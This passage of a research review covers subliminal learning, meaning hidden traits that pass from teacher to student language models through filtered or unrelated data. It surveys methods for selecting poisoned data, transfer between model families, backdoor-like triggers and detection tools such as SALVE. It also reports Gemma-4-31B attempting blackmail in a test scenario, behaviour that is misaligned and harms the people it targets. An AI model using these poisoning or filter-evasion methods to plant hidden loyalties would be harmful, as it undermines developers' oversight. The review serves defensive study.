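Suitable data can even be found in existing collections, without a teacher writing any of it. The method in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, February 2026) selects from preference data, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. A scoring model π measures how much an instruction s, such as one to love owls, would shift its own preference between the two:

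w = [log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

The first bracket measures how much the model favours the preferred response with the instruction, and the second measures the same without it. If the preferred and other responses have log probabilities of −39 and −44 with the instruction, and −40 and −42 without it, then w = 5 − 2 = 3. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores. A student trained on them with DPO then behaves somewhat as if it had received the instruction, even though the pairs appear unrelated to it.

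The method is called logit-linear selection, and it relies on an approximation for the log probability of a response:

log π(r|p, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

Here ψ(s) is a vector that depends only on the instruction, and φ(p, r) is a vector that depends only on the prompt and response. Writing ψ₀ for the vector with no instruction, the score becomes

w ≈ [ψ(s) − ψ₀] · [φ(p, r⁺) − φ(p, r⁻)]

A high score therefore means that the difference between the two responses points in the same direction as the instruction's effect. This alignment may be only slight in each selected pair. But when the student trains on thousands of pairs, these small components add up while the unrelated differences largely cancel out, so the student moves from ψ₀ towards ψ(s).

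Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, applied the method to more worrying traits. They used a small model to score about 740,000 existing preference pairs and kept 25,000 for each trait. Training on the selected pairs made students more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random pairs did. Some of these students were built on different models from the scoring model, a case that the theorem about a shared start doesn't cover. The selected pairs may therefore contain faint semantic cues. For example, a set chosen for sycophancy could favour slightly more agreeable responses.

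### A single direction inside the model

The theorem also doesn't cover the most common experiment, in which the teacher is the original model with a standing instruction, because the teacher's weights haven't changed and so there is no D. For this case, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

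Let h(x) be the original model's activations on a prompt x, measured where its answer is about to begin. Blank and colleagues defined the teacher vector as the average change caused by the trait instruction, compared with a neutral one:

v_teacher = average over x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

The student vector is the average change caused by fine-tuning, with the neutral instruction in both cases:

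v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

During training, the change in the student's activations increasingly aligned with the teacher vector. For students trained on lists from a neutral teacher, the cosine between the two stayed at about 0.1. The researchers then added or removed the vectors at different stages to test whether they cause the transfer.

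| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the teacher writes its lists | The new student acquires almost none of the trait |
| Replace the teacher's instruction with the teacher vector | The new student acquires the trait |
| Add the student vector to the original model, without training | The original model shows the trait |
| Undo the change along the student vector in a trained student | More than half of the trait disappears |

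The results were similar when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning and when it wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text instead of listing numbers.

If this account is right, the earlier derivation applies with the teacher vector in place of εD and the activations in place of the weights. Training on the teacher's lists should then push the student's activations along the teacher vector, and Blank and colleagues found a small but consistent component of the gradient in that direction. Adding the vector to the original model at a single position in each prompt also made the teacher's number lists more predictable, closing about 32% of the gap in predictability between no instruction and the full instruction. A student can therefore lower its loss by learning the vector.

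This suggests how numbers can transmit a preference for cats. The teacher vector has some effects with a recognisable meaning, such as mentioning cats, and others specific to the model, such as writing certain numbers slightly more often. A filter removes text that shows the first kind of effect but leaves text that shows the second. The student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers, and the vector also makes the student favour cats.

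The account may also explain why some traits fail to pass. Students of teachers steered with random vectors learned those vectors too, but their behaviour showed no recognisable trait. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.75) between how often the original model named an animal when they added that animal's teacher vector and how often a trained student named it. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the original model, and the preference didn't pass to the student.

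A vector's failure to steer the original model doesn't prove that a student can't pick up the trait. Using a different training setup, Feng and colleagues found that preferences for rabbits and frogs passed strongly between copies of the same Qwen model. A single average vector may miss part of the instruction's effect, or a student may amplify an effect that is too weak to show when researchers add the vector directly.

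Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree with Blank and colleagues more directly. They found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of instructed teachers did not. Blank and colleagues had found that the vector accounted for much of the effect in students of instructed teachers. The two results are hard to reconcile unless how much a single vector explains depends heavily on the model and the measurement method. Hadley and Gultepe also found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in one model and 1.8 times as strong in another, which they take as a sign that structures in the weights that carry no meaning play a crucial part.

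The account may also be incomplete for more complex traits. On the random-network task of Dubiński and colleagues, a steering vector matched the student on ordinary inputs but not on inputs between whole numbers. Feng and colleagues tested their French backdoor by keeping only the strongest directions of the teacher's weight change in each part of the model. One direction was enough to reproduce nearly all of the French answers, but it took about three to reproduce the teacher's full difference in probability between questions with female and male names. A conditional loyalty would presumably need several directions as well, since the model must both recognise the condition and act on it.

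The steering-vector explanation doesn't fit the digit network. When Blank and colleagues let a student adjust only the constant terms added at each layer, which is equivalent to learning a steering vector, its accuracy stayed close to 10%. They leave that case unexplained and don't claim that steering vectors account for all of subliminal learning.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that the effect depends on one convenient training method, LoRA, which would make these accounts matter less in practice. The researchers trained students on 10,000 lists with LoRA additions of different ranks. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low or very high ones. The best rank was 8 for cats but higher for eagles. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

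Feng and colleagues traced the inverted U to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer of the preference was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. Full fine-tuning also worked with enough data, as in their experiments with 500,000 lists.

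They argue that what matters is regularisation, a general name for methods that hold a model back from fitting its training data too freely. A low rank is one form. Another is a penalty that shrinks the trained weights after each step, for example

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

where θ is a weight in the LoRA addition, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. With 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-128 addition never named cats. With a penalty, a student of the same rank named them about 80% of the time. The change in its weights had also become much simpler, with 87% of its squared size in a single direction instead of 15%.

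One plausible reason is that a student can fit a small dataset in two ways. It can memorise the lists, which takes many separate adjustments, or it can adopt the one internal change that made the teacher write them. Regularisation makes memorising harder, and so does adding new lists, because there is more to memorise. Repeating old lists does not, which would explain why the number of different lists mattered more than the amount of training. Developers often use regularisation to limit unwanted side effects of fine-tuning, but here it strengthens one.

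A trait that needs more than one direction should pass less well when the rank is too low. The French backdoor passed most strongly at ranks 3 to 8 and less strongly at ranks 1 and 2. Letter counting passed about equally well at ranks from 1 to 128. Each of these experiments used only one teacher, so the best rank may depend on how that teacher was trained rather than on how complex the trait is.

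The results of Feng and colleagues may overstate how strongly traits usually pass, because at each rank they chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherently. A developer unaware of the trait would be more likely to choose the learning rate that produces the model best at predicting new data. When Feng and colleagues chose it that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs passed only weakly at any rank.

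Nief and colleagues also objected that the effect depends on context, and the retuning doesn't answer this. Their students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing text that introduces the model by name. With that prompt in place, students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 39% of answers at rank 8, compared with 2.6% without it. Most of the effect remained when the researchers switched the LoRA addition on only at the tokens of the model's name, and very little remained when they switched it on everywhere else. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results don't show whether the preference would survive without it.

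The default prompt therefore works rather like an accidental trigger. In the toy model that treats a backdoor as a gate, training has opened the gate only when the familiar text appears. A developer who tested the student with a different system prompt could miss a trait that users with the default prompt would see. An attacker couldn't rely on the trait once a customer replaced that prompt.

### Does the optimiser matter?

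Researchers also disagree about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so that weights with large gradients don't dominate the update.

Blank and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed to students trained with Adam but not to those trained with SGD, even when they adjusted the learning rates so that both ended with similar losses. They traced the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients outweigh the small component along the teacher vector. Transfer still occurred when they froze the 10% of weights for which Adam takes the smallest steps and gave all the others a common step size. Adam therefore probably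 helps mainly by keeping those few weights from dominating.

Nief and colleagues, however, reported that SGD worked about as well as Adam, a result that Blank and colleagues could not reproduce. Feng and colleagues found that SGD works, but only with a much larger learning rate and more data. After 4,500 steps, an SGD student had acquired the preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. An Adam student did acquire it from the repeated lists. So Adam isn't necessary, but it greatly reduces the data needed. The results still conflict, because Nief and colleagues got transfer with SGD from datasets of only 10,000 lists.

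The theorem doesn't predict Adam's advantage. It assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling of each weight's update can break the guarantee. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its liking for owls is a + 3b, and the output to imitate is 4a − b. Training a teacher to like owls moves its weights in the direction (1, 3), which raises the output, so the student has to raise its output too. Gradient descent does this by moving the student's weights in the direction (4, −1), which increases its liking for owls. Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, in the direction (1, −1), which decreases it. Language models acquire traits more readily with Adam, so the reason must depend on how their gradients are distributed, which the theorem doesn't take into account. Blank and colleagues say they have no principled explanation for it either.

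### What the accounts explain together, and what they leave open

The accounts conflict in places, but they mostly describe different parts of one process. An instruction or earlier training shifts the teacher's internal activations, which changes a small share of the tokens it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can learn to reproduce those tokens by making a similar shift, and is more likely to make that shift when its training favours simple changes. When the trait is a simple preference, a shift along a single direction in the activations accounts for much of the effect.

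The data can contain the trait even if the student doesn't acquire it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts showed this for a teacher with a standing instruction s*. Suppose someone keeps the original model's weights fixed and looks for the instruction s that best predicts the teacher's data. The expected loss is

L(s) = average entropy of the teacher's answers + average KL(p_s* ‖ p_s)

where p_s is the distribution of the model's answers under instruction s. The first term doesn't depend on s. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when s = s*. Under mild conditions no other instruction does as well, so unlimited data would identify the teacher's instruction. The proof assumes that the teacher samples from its full probabilities and that nobody filters the results, which is rarely true in practice.

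Students trained in the usual way on lists written by two Llama models showed very little change, but Hu, Koyejo and Potts could often recover an instruction naming the right animal from those lists. When they trained a different set of the student's weights, the preference passed in these models too. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that one training method missed a signal that another would pick up. A developer can't conclude that a dataset is safe just because one student trained on it turned out normal.

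None of the accounts can yet predict how strongly a trait will transfer, given the teacher, the data and the training method. They don't explain why a preference for leopards still doesn't pass reliably under conditions where a preference for kangaroos does, or why a student whose teacher loves vermilion comes to prefer red. Evidence is most limited for the traits that most resemble a secret loyalty. A general lean towards a principal might pass as a single direction, much like a love of cats. A loyalty that depends on recognising an opportunity and choosing how to use it would probably need more than a single direction, and there is no method for calculating in advance how much of it a student would acquire.

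## Transfer between different models

When Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, it seemed to work only between copies of the same model. A preference sometimes passed from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, but training a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o had almost no effect. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, wrote that the effect "only occurs when the teacher and student share the same base model". The theorem about a shared starting point made this claim plausible but did not prove it.

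In later experiments, hidden traits also passed between different models, usually weakly through lists of numbers and often strongly through ordinary text. Outsiders who poison a public dataset may therefore still be able to use this method, even though they rarely know which model will train on their data. Developers who distil from another company's model also have reason to worry about its hidden traits.

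### Varying what two models have in common

Two copies of a model share their size, architecture, starting weights, training text and the order in which they saw that text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied these properties separately, using versions of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, that differ in only one or two of them. Some public Pythia versions that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers retrained two models themselves.

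All of these models were only pretrained, so they complete sentences instead of answering questions. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 of these lists. Control students trained on lists from the original model. The researchers then measured the probability that each student gave the animal as the next word, averaged over 50 new sentences.

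The results varied greatly with the training settings, so an average could have hidden an effect that appeared in only some runs. Tang and colleagues therefore counted exceedances, which are students that gave the animal a higher probability than the highest-scoring control. To estimate how many would occur by chance, they shuffled the labels "treated" and "control" 20,000 times and recounted after each shuffle. The chance limit in the table is the 95th percentile of those counts. The gains cover only the exceedances and are measured in percentage points over the matching control student.

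| Teacher and student | Share of runs that were exceedances | Exceedances (chance limit) | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 5,806 (258) | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, different data order | 47% | 5,730 (383) | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights | 16% | 957 (264) | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 5,010 (586) | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 907 (62) | 9.6 | 50.2 |
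| OLMo, different corpus | 37% | 785 (101) | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights | 48% | 501 (61) | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 767 (101) | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1,703 (401) | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 774 (229) | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every condition, far more runs beat the highest control than chance would produce, so none of the shared properties is necessary for transfer. The effect is much weaker without them, however. The median gain falls from 35.3 points for the same Pythia model to 0.8 when both the starting weights and the data order differ, and it is 2.5 between Pythia and OLMo. These medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out the runs that did not beat the highest control, which were 86% of the runs between Pythia and OLMo. A few combinations of teacher, student and settings still transferred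 the preference strongly.

The two model families differ in which shared property matters most. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped more than sharing the data order. In OLMo, models that shared only their corpus had a slightly larger median gain than models that shared only their starting weights. The OLMo results therefore show little sign of the special role that starting weights have in the theorem.

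Tang and colleagues often found the strongest transfer between different Pythia models after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. OLMo students showed almost no such decline. Pythia and OLMo split text into tokens in similar ways, which may have helped transfer. Most of the evidence concerns animals, with fewer tests on trees and colours.

### Good teachers and good students

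Reversing the roles of two models can change the strength of transfer considerably. To investigate this, Tang and colleagues used 13 checkpoints from a model's pretraining and tried every combination of teacher and student. The transfer T from checkpoint i to checkpoint j was approximately

T(i, j) ≈ a_i b_j

where a_i measures how well checkpoint i teaches and b_j how well checkpoint j learns. With a correction for how close together the checkpoints are, this explained 90–97% of the variation in results that the researchers had held back when fitting it.

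Suppose model A has a teaching factor of 0.9 and a learning factor of 0.1, while model B has a learning factor of 0.8. Ignoring the correction, A transfers 0.09 to a copy of itself but 0.72 to B. Similarly, teachers made from the Pythia checkpoint at 85,000 training steps gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave that checkpoint itself. This is another reason not to judge a dataset by its effect on a single student.

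Tang and colleagues also tested soft labels. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little of it from any of them.

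Much of that signal was not hidden, however. The text did not mention bears, but bear-related tokens appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. In a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, the researchers removed animal names from the calculation. Almost nothing then passed from the smallest Pythia model to the next larger one, though some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model.

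### How much the numbers alone can carry

Number lists contain no such names, so Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequency of each number was enough to pass on a preference. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. They then took lists from the original model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, so no number depended on the prompt or its neighbours.

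Between copies of the same Pythia model, these artificial lists produced 40–92% as much transfer as the teacher's own lists. In OLMo, they produced 5–36%. Earlier, Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect in larger, instruction-tuned models. The signal may therefore lie mainly in the numbers' frequencies in some models and mainly in their order in others. These tests used the same model as teacher and student, so they don't show what carries a preference between model families.

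Feng and colleagues used larger models to test transfer between model families. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write one million number lists, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B and a fresh copy of Qwen on the lists. The Llama student named cats as its favourite animal in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Under the same settings, the Qwen student named them in 57–80%. Each setting was run only once, although runs with a fifth of the data showed the same gap. The study compared the Llama student with Llama before this training, not with a control student trained on neutral lists, so part of the small increase could come from training on any number lists.

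### Preferences passed through ordinary answers

Ordinary text produced much larger effects. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues instructed a teacher model to feel positively about a named entity, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer general-purpose prompts concisely. They removed answers that mentioned or hinted at the entity, first by matching words and then with an AI judge that had been told which entity to look for. A student model trained on the remaining answers appears to learn only to be brief.

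The researchers asked each student 50 variants of a question about its favourite president, religion and so on. The table gives the share of answers that named the target after the students trained on text from Google's Gemma-3-12B. The GPT students trained on a larger dataset than the other three, from which the researchers had randomly removed a tenth of the examples.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
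|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |

Students trained on clean answers almost never named the targets. Similarity to the teacher does not predict the results, since Gemma-4-12B comes from the same developer as the teacher but acquired the preference for Reagan least. No student stands out as generally susceptible either. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate for Reagan but the lowest for Catholicism.

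Students sometimes acquire a preference related to the teacher's rather than the same one. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier report on the same method, describes students that favoured Lenin after training on data from a pro-Stalin teacher, and students that favoured Eastern Orthodoxy when the teacher was pro-Catholic. Stricter filtering seemed to reduce the precision of transfer more than its strength. Zhao and Zhong saw a similar drift in preferences with number lists.

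The researchers also tested 30 public figures as targets, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher and three sizes of Gemma 3 as students. A larger proportion of the preferences passed to the bigger students. A student's preference for a figure tended to increase more if it already favoured that figure, though this pattern was noisy in the largest student. All 30 figures were well known, so the results may not hold for obscure targets.

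A conditional preference could also pass between model families. The teacher rewrote prompts while instructed to favour Reagan, and answered them while instructed to favour Catholicism. The researchers filtered these examples and mixed them with an equal number of clean ones. Student models from several families then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned an unrelated subject. Using Catholicism as the condition and Reagan as the preference worked much less well.

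### Why the poisoned share matters

The type of prompt made a large difference. The researchers sorted prompts by how many different good answers they allowed, from arithmetic to requests for a story. With Catholicism as the target, a Gemma 3 student trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts named it more than half the time. With the same number of answers to prompts in the middle of the range, the rate was below 20%.

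The effect also depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors.

The two findings are compatible, because clean data competes with a general preference but not with a backdoor. Let ε be the poisoned share, and let p_T and p_C be the probabilities with which the poisoned teacher and a clean model give an answer y to a prompt x. With enough data, a student lowers its average loss as far as possible when its own probabilities are

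q(y|x) = ε p_T(y|x) + (1 − ε) p_C(y|x)

The size of the dataset does not appear in this formula. Both of the datasets above have ε = 0.4, so they pull the student towards the same mixture. If a trigger t occurs only in poisoned examples, there are no clean answers to prompts that contain it, and the best the student can do is

q(y|x, t) = p_T(y|x, t)

whatever ε is. The student then needs only enough poisoned examples to learn the response, which makes their number the thing that counts.

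Feng and colleagues confirmed that clean answers weaken Gemma-3-12B's preference for Reagan, and small shares of poisoned data had no visible effect. An outsider who can slip a few hundred documents into a vast dataset would therefore gain little from this method, at least without a trigger. Distillation is more dangerous because a single teacher model may generate all of the student's fine-tuning data.

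### The dispute over semantic cues

Researchers disagree about whether faint semantic cues explain why ordinary text passes preferences between different models more readily than numbers do. As a commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* pointed out, a real-world association, such as the one between tweed and Britain, should be able to carry a preference to an unrelated model, but an association that exists only inside the teacher model should not.

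*Phantom Transfer* suggests a similar explanation: models may learn common associations during pretraining that link patterns of wording and framing to the targets. The paper says that the features responsible remain unknown. Its critics are more confident that the text contains meaning a careful reader could find.

Casademunt, de la Fuente and colleagues argue that phantom transfer depends on very subtle cues in the meaning of the data (*Phantom transfer works via extremely subtle semantic cues*, 2026). Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found that people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading the data. Conmy also doubts that the filters caught related ideas, such as rain or fish and chips, which could point to Britain (*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, 2026). Shah and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Covert influence between language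 models* (June 2026). According to Jürß and Liò, Shah and colleagues attribute transfer between different models to a semantic effect, in contrast to the non-semantic effect in subliminal learning (*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, 2026).

Feng and colleagues tested the role of cues. They listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about 1 in 200 of the published training examples contained one. A different AI judge rejected roughly half of a sample of these examples, but only 2% of examples without such words. When the researchers generated a new dataset and filtered it with this judge, students named Catholicism about half as often at LoRA rank 1, and the reduction was larger at rank 256. Each result comes from a single run. If the judge rejected new examples at a similar rate, removing only a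 few percent of the data roughly halved the effect, which is strong evidence that cues contribute to it.

The remaining half could come from weaker cues or from something else. One of the researchers who developed the method suggested in the discussion of *Subliminal Learning Across Models* that tiny pushes from many examples add up. Logit-linear selection relies on the same effect. Suppose each example moves the student towards the trait by μ on average, with independent random variation of size σ. After n examples, the total push is nμ, while the random part grows only as σ√n, so their ratio is

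(μ/σ)√n

If the signal-to-noise ratio μ/σ is 0.05, a single answer is almost all noise. Over 10,000 answers, the ratio rises to 5, which is enough for a clear shift. Filtering out the most obvious answers lowers μ but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero.

Other results also fit the semantic explanation. Open-ended prompts leave more room for associations, and much of the preference survived when another model reworded every answer. Schrodi and colleagues had found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed transfer through number lists, so the signal in ordinary text seems less tied to exact tokens than the signal in number lists.

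Two other findings fit less well. *Phantom Transfer* also generated data by steering a model towards the target sentiment, and left the answers unfiltered. These answers openly expressed the sentiment but usually transferred it less well than the filtered answers had. The comparison is imperfect because the steering vector came from Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model than the usual teacher. The second finding is that mixing open-ended poisoned answers with highly constrained poisoned ones worked better than mixing them with clean ones. Constrained answers offer little room for cues, so they might carry a signal without readable meaning. They might also carry almost nothing, and the clean answers may simply counteract the sentiment more.

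### Traits that a released model already has

Conmy found that a trait passed between model families even though the teacher was not instructed to prefer anything. Google's Gemma-3-27B tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy had it answer 20,000 ordinary prompts, removed every answer in which an AI judge detected any negative emotion, and trained a pretrained Qwen model on the rest. In later conversations, the student's replies averaged 0.68 on a ten-point scale of negative emotion, higher than those of a student trained on Llama's answers. Removing about twice as many answers lowered the average only to 0.63. The student expressed much less distress than its teacher, and most of its negative remarks were mild.

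A second experiment involved a trait closer to a political loyalty. Qwen3.5-9B often denies documented facts that are embarrassing to the Chinese government. Conmy trained a small Llama model on Qwen's answers to the same kind of ordinary prompts, after removing the 4 of 20,000 examples that a classifier marked as sensitive for China. The trained model denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% for the original Llama model. Conmy notes that more general political content in the answers may be responsible, so the classifier could have covered too narrow a topic.

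Other traits transferred less reliably. Gemma-4-31B attempts blackmail almost every time in a standard test scenario where its goals conflict with those of the company it works for. Training on its answers raised the rate in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% to 26%, but left it at 0–1% in the Qwen student. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play made no difference to the Nemotron student, but keeping those prompts and replacing their answers with ones from another model cut its rate to 8.7%. Similarly, adding 660 honest answers about China lowered the Llama student's rate of denial to about 5%. Good answers on the relevant subject directly counteract the trait, whereas after deletion the student still generalises from the teacher's other answers.

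### Reach against detectability

If many models can learn from the same signal, another model or a statistical test may also be able to find it. A signal that depends on one model's weights would be harder for other models to detect, but it would also affect them less. An attacker might therefore have to choose between affecting many models and avoiding detection.

Jürß and Liò provide evidence for this trade-off. They used a standard program that turns text into vectors, φ, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. For a dataset of n prompts q with answers a, they calculated

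Φ = (1/n) Σ [φ(a) − φ(clean answer to q)]

and looked for the candidate words closest to Φ. Averaging removes much of the random variation between answers, for the same reason that small pushes can add up in a student. When they used an unbiased copy of the teacher for the clean answers, a word related to the true target was among the 20 closest for 97% of datasets. Words related to a given wrong target appeared in 7% of cases. This corresponds to a Matthews correlation of 0.83, where 1 means perfect identification and 0 means guessing. When they did not know the teacher and used other models for the clean answers, the correlation fell to 0.46.

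The traces varied with the teacher. For a preference for the UK, text from GPT-4.1 lay close to colloquial words such as "telly" and "bloke", and text from Gemma to "antiques" and "pub". The method often finds a general subject, such as religion, rather than the exact target, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism. Every dataset in the test was fully poisoned with a single preference. A signal that reaches several model families is therefore detectable under favourable conditions, but may not be easy to detect in a developer's mixed data.

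Number lists are a useful check on the trade-off because they have no readable meaning. Tang and colleagues used them to pass preferences between Pythia and OLMo, which shows that a signal doesn't have to be readable to reach another model. The typical gain was small, though, and Feng and colleagues got only a few percent from Qwen to Llama with a million lists.

A list of numbers with no readable meaning can still be detectable. In Pythia, the frequencies of the numbers carried much of the preference between copies of the same model, and anyone with comparable lists from an unbiased copy could compare the counts. They could tell from an unusual count that something had changed the teacher, but not which animal it preferred.

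The trade-off therefore holds better for strong transfer than for transfer in general. In these experiments, the large effects between model families came mostly from text with traces of meaning, or from soft labels that put visibly higher probability on the animal's name. The trade-off is weaker for an insider who knows which base model the student will use, because number lists can strongly transfer a simple preference between copies of that model without containing any meaning a reader could find.

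## Tests of detection: what can be found in the data and in the trained model

To find a hidden behaviour, a developer can filter the training data, compare it with clean data or examine the trained model. Filters check training examples one at a time and remove those that look suspicious. Dataset comparisons test whether many examples, taken together, differ from clean data. Examining the trained model means looking at its answers, its internal activations or the change in its weights.

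Filters work well when the poison is visible in individual examples. In one test from *Phantom Transfer*, an AI judge told what to look for flagged every item in the dataset of facts about Hitler. When no single example stands out, filtering and rewriting individual examples have reduced transfer but have not reliably stopped it.

### Rare poison and pooled evidence

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 250 of 1,000,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them but flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned examples and about 10,000 clean ones, so only 2.2% of the flagged examples are poisoned. A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic, since a general-purpose AI judge in *Phantom Transfer* flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

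The developer could still delete everything the filter flagged. This would remove about 1% of the data and leave 25 poisoned examples, perhaps too few to plant even a simple backdoor. But the developer would not learn whether anyone had attacked the dataset, because the filter would flag almost as many examples in a clean one.

To answer that question, the developer can compare the number of flags with the number expected from clean data. If the filter flags a share f of clean examples, and a share f + d of a suspect dataset with n examples, the excess in standard deviations is about

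z = d√n / √(f(1 − f))

Suppose a teacher with a hidden preference wrote an entire dataset, and the filter flags 1.5% of its answers instead of 1%. A single flag would be almost no evidence, but 10,000 examples would produce about 150 flags instead of 100, an excess of five standard deviations.

Pooling helps much less with the 250 poisoned examples in a million. In that case, d is only 0.022 percentage points, so the excess is about 2.2 standard deviations. To notice it, the developer would have to know the filter's usual error rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

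Poisoning is easier to detect if the developer knows which examples belong together. Suppose all 250 poisoned examples came from one supplier that contributed 5,000 examples. That supplier's data would produce about 270 flags instead of the 50 expected from clean data, an excess of more than 30 standard deviations.

Such grouping requires provenance records, which document where data came from. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends tracking datasets and using cryptographic signatures, which let a developer check who supplied a file and whether anyone has changed it since. A valid signature doesn't mean the file was clean when the supplier signed it. Signatures also would not stop an insider from tampering with data before it is signed, or the company's own teacher model from passing on a hidden preference. Verifying provenance for very large datasets remains an open problem.

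### Finding the instruction that best explains a dataset

Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) to search for the instruction that best predicts a dataset, which under ideal conditions is the one the teacher received. Trying every possible text is out of the question, so the method begins with something easier to adjust than words:

1. The researchers put 128 adjustable vectors where the model's standing instruction would normally go. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the vectors by gradient descent until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
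2. They ask the same model to repeat its standing instruction. Its answer is an attempt to put the vectors into words.
3. They sample 64 possible opening sentences in this way. They then use each sentence as the instruction, in place of the vectors, and measure how well the model predicts 256 of the training examples.
4. They keep the four best openings, sample 16 possible next sentences for each, and score the results again. After up to 12 rounds, they choose the version with the lowest loss.

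The scoring is necessary because the model often responds with something generic, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from teachers that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the right animal. The average loss on new lists was 0.516 with the model's default instruction, 0.437 with SALVE's and 0.410 with the teacher's own, so SALVE closed about three-quarters of the gap between the default and the teacher's instruction. Given the recovered instructions, the original model named the teacher's animal 88% of the time.

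Seven other search methods never produced the animal's name in 20 runs each. Some found gibberish that predicted the lists fairly well, so a low loss doesn't guarantee readable text. An earlier method that also asks the model to put vectors into words succeeded in 17 runs. A version of SALVE that sampled complete answers instead of building them sentence by sentence succeeded in 18. In this test, success came mainly from asking the model to put the vectors into words.

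Real datasets usually mix several sources, so the researchers also diluted the lists with neutral numbers. SALVE began to name the animal at about the concentration where students began to acquire the preference. It worked far less well when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, a candidate text named the animal, but the search selected a different text that predicted the data better. A loyalty trained into a teacher's weights may be similarly hard to express as an instruction.

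To test SALVE on ordinary text, the researchers used preference data selected to make students sycophantic or misaligned. An AI auditor read each instruction SALVE recovered and made five guesses about how training would change a model. On average, one of the five guesses was right 62% of the time for sycophancy and 74% for misalignment. With randomly selected preference data, the success rate was almost always near zero. This control was needed because SALVE produces an instruction for any dataset, including a clean one.

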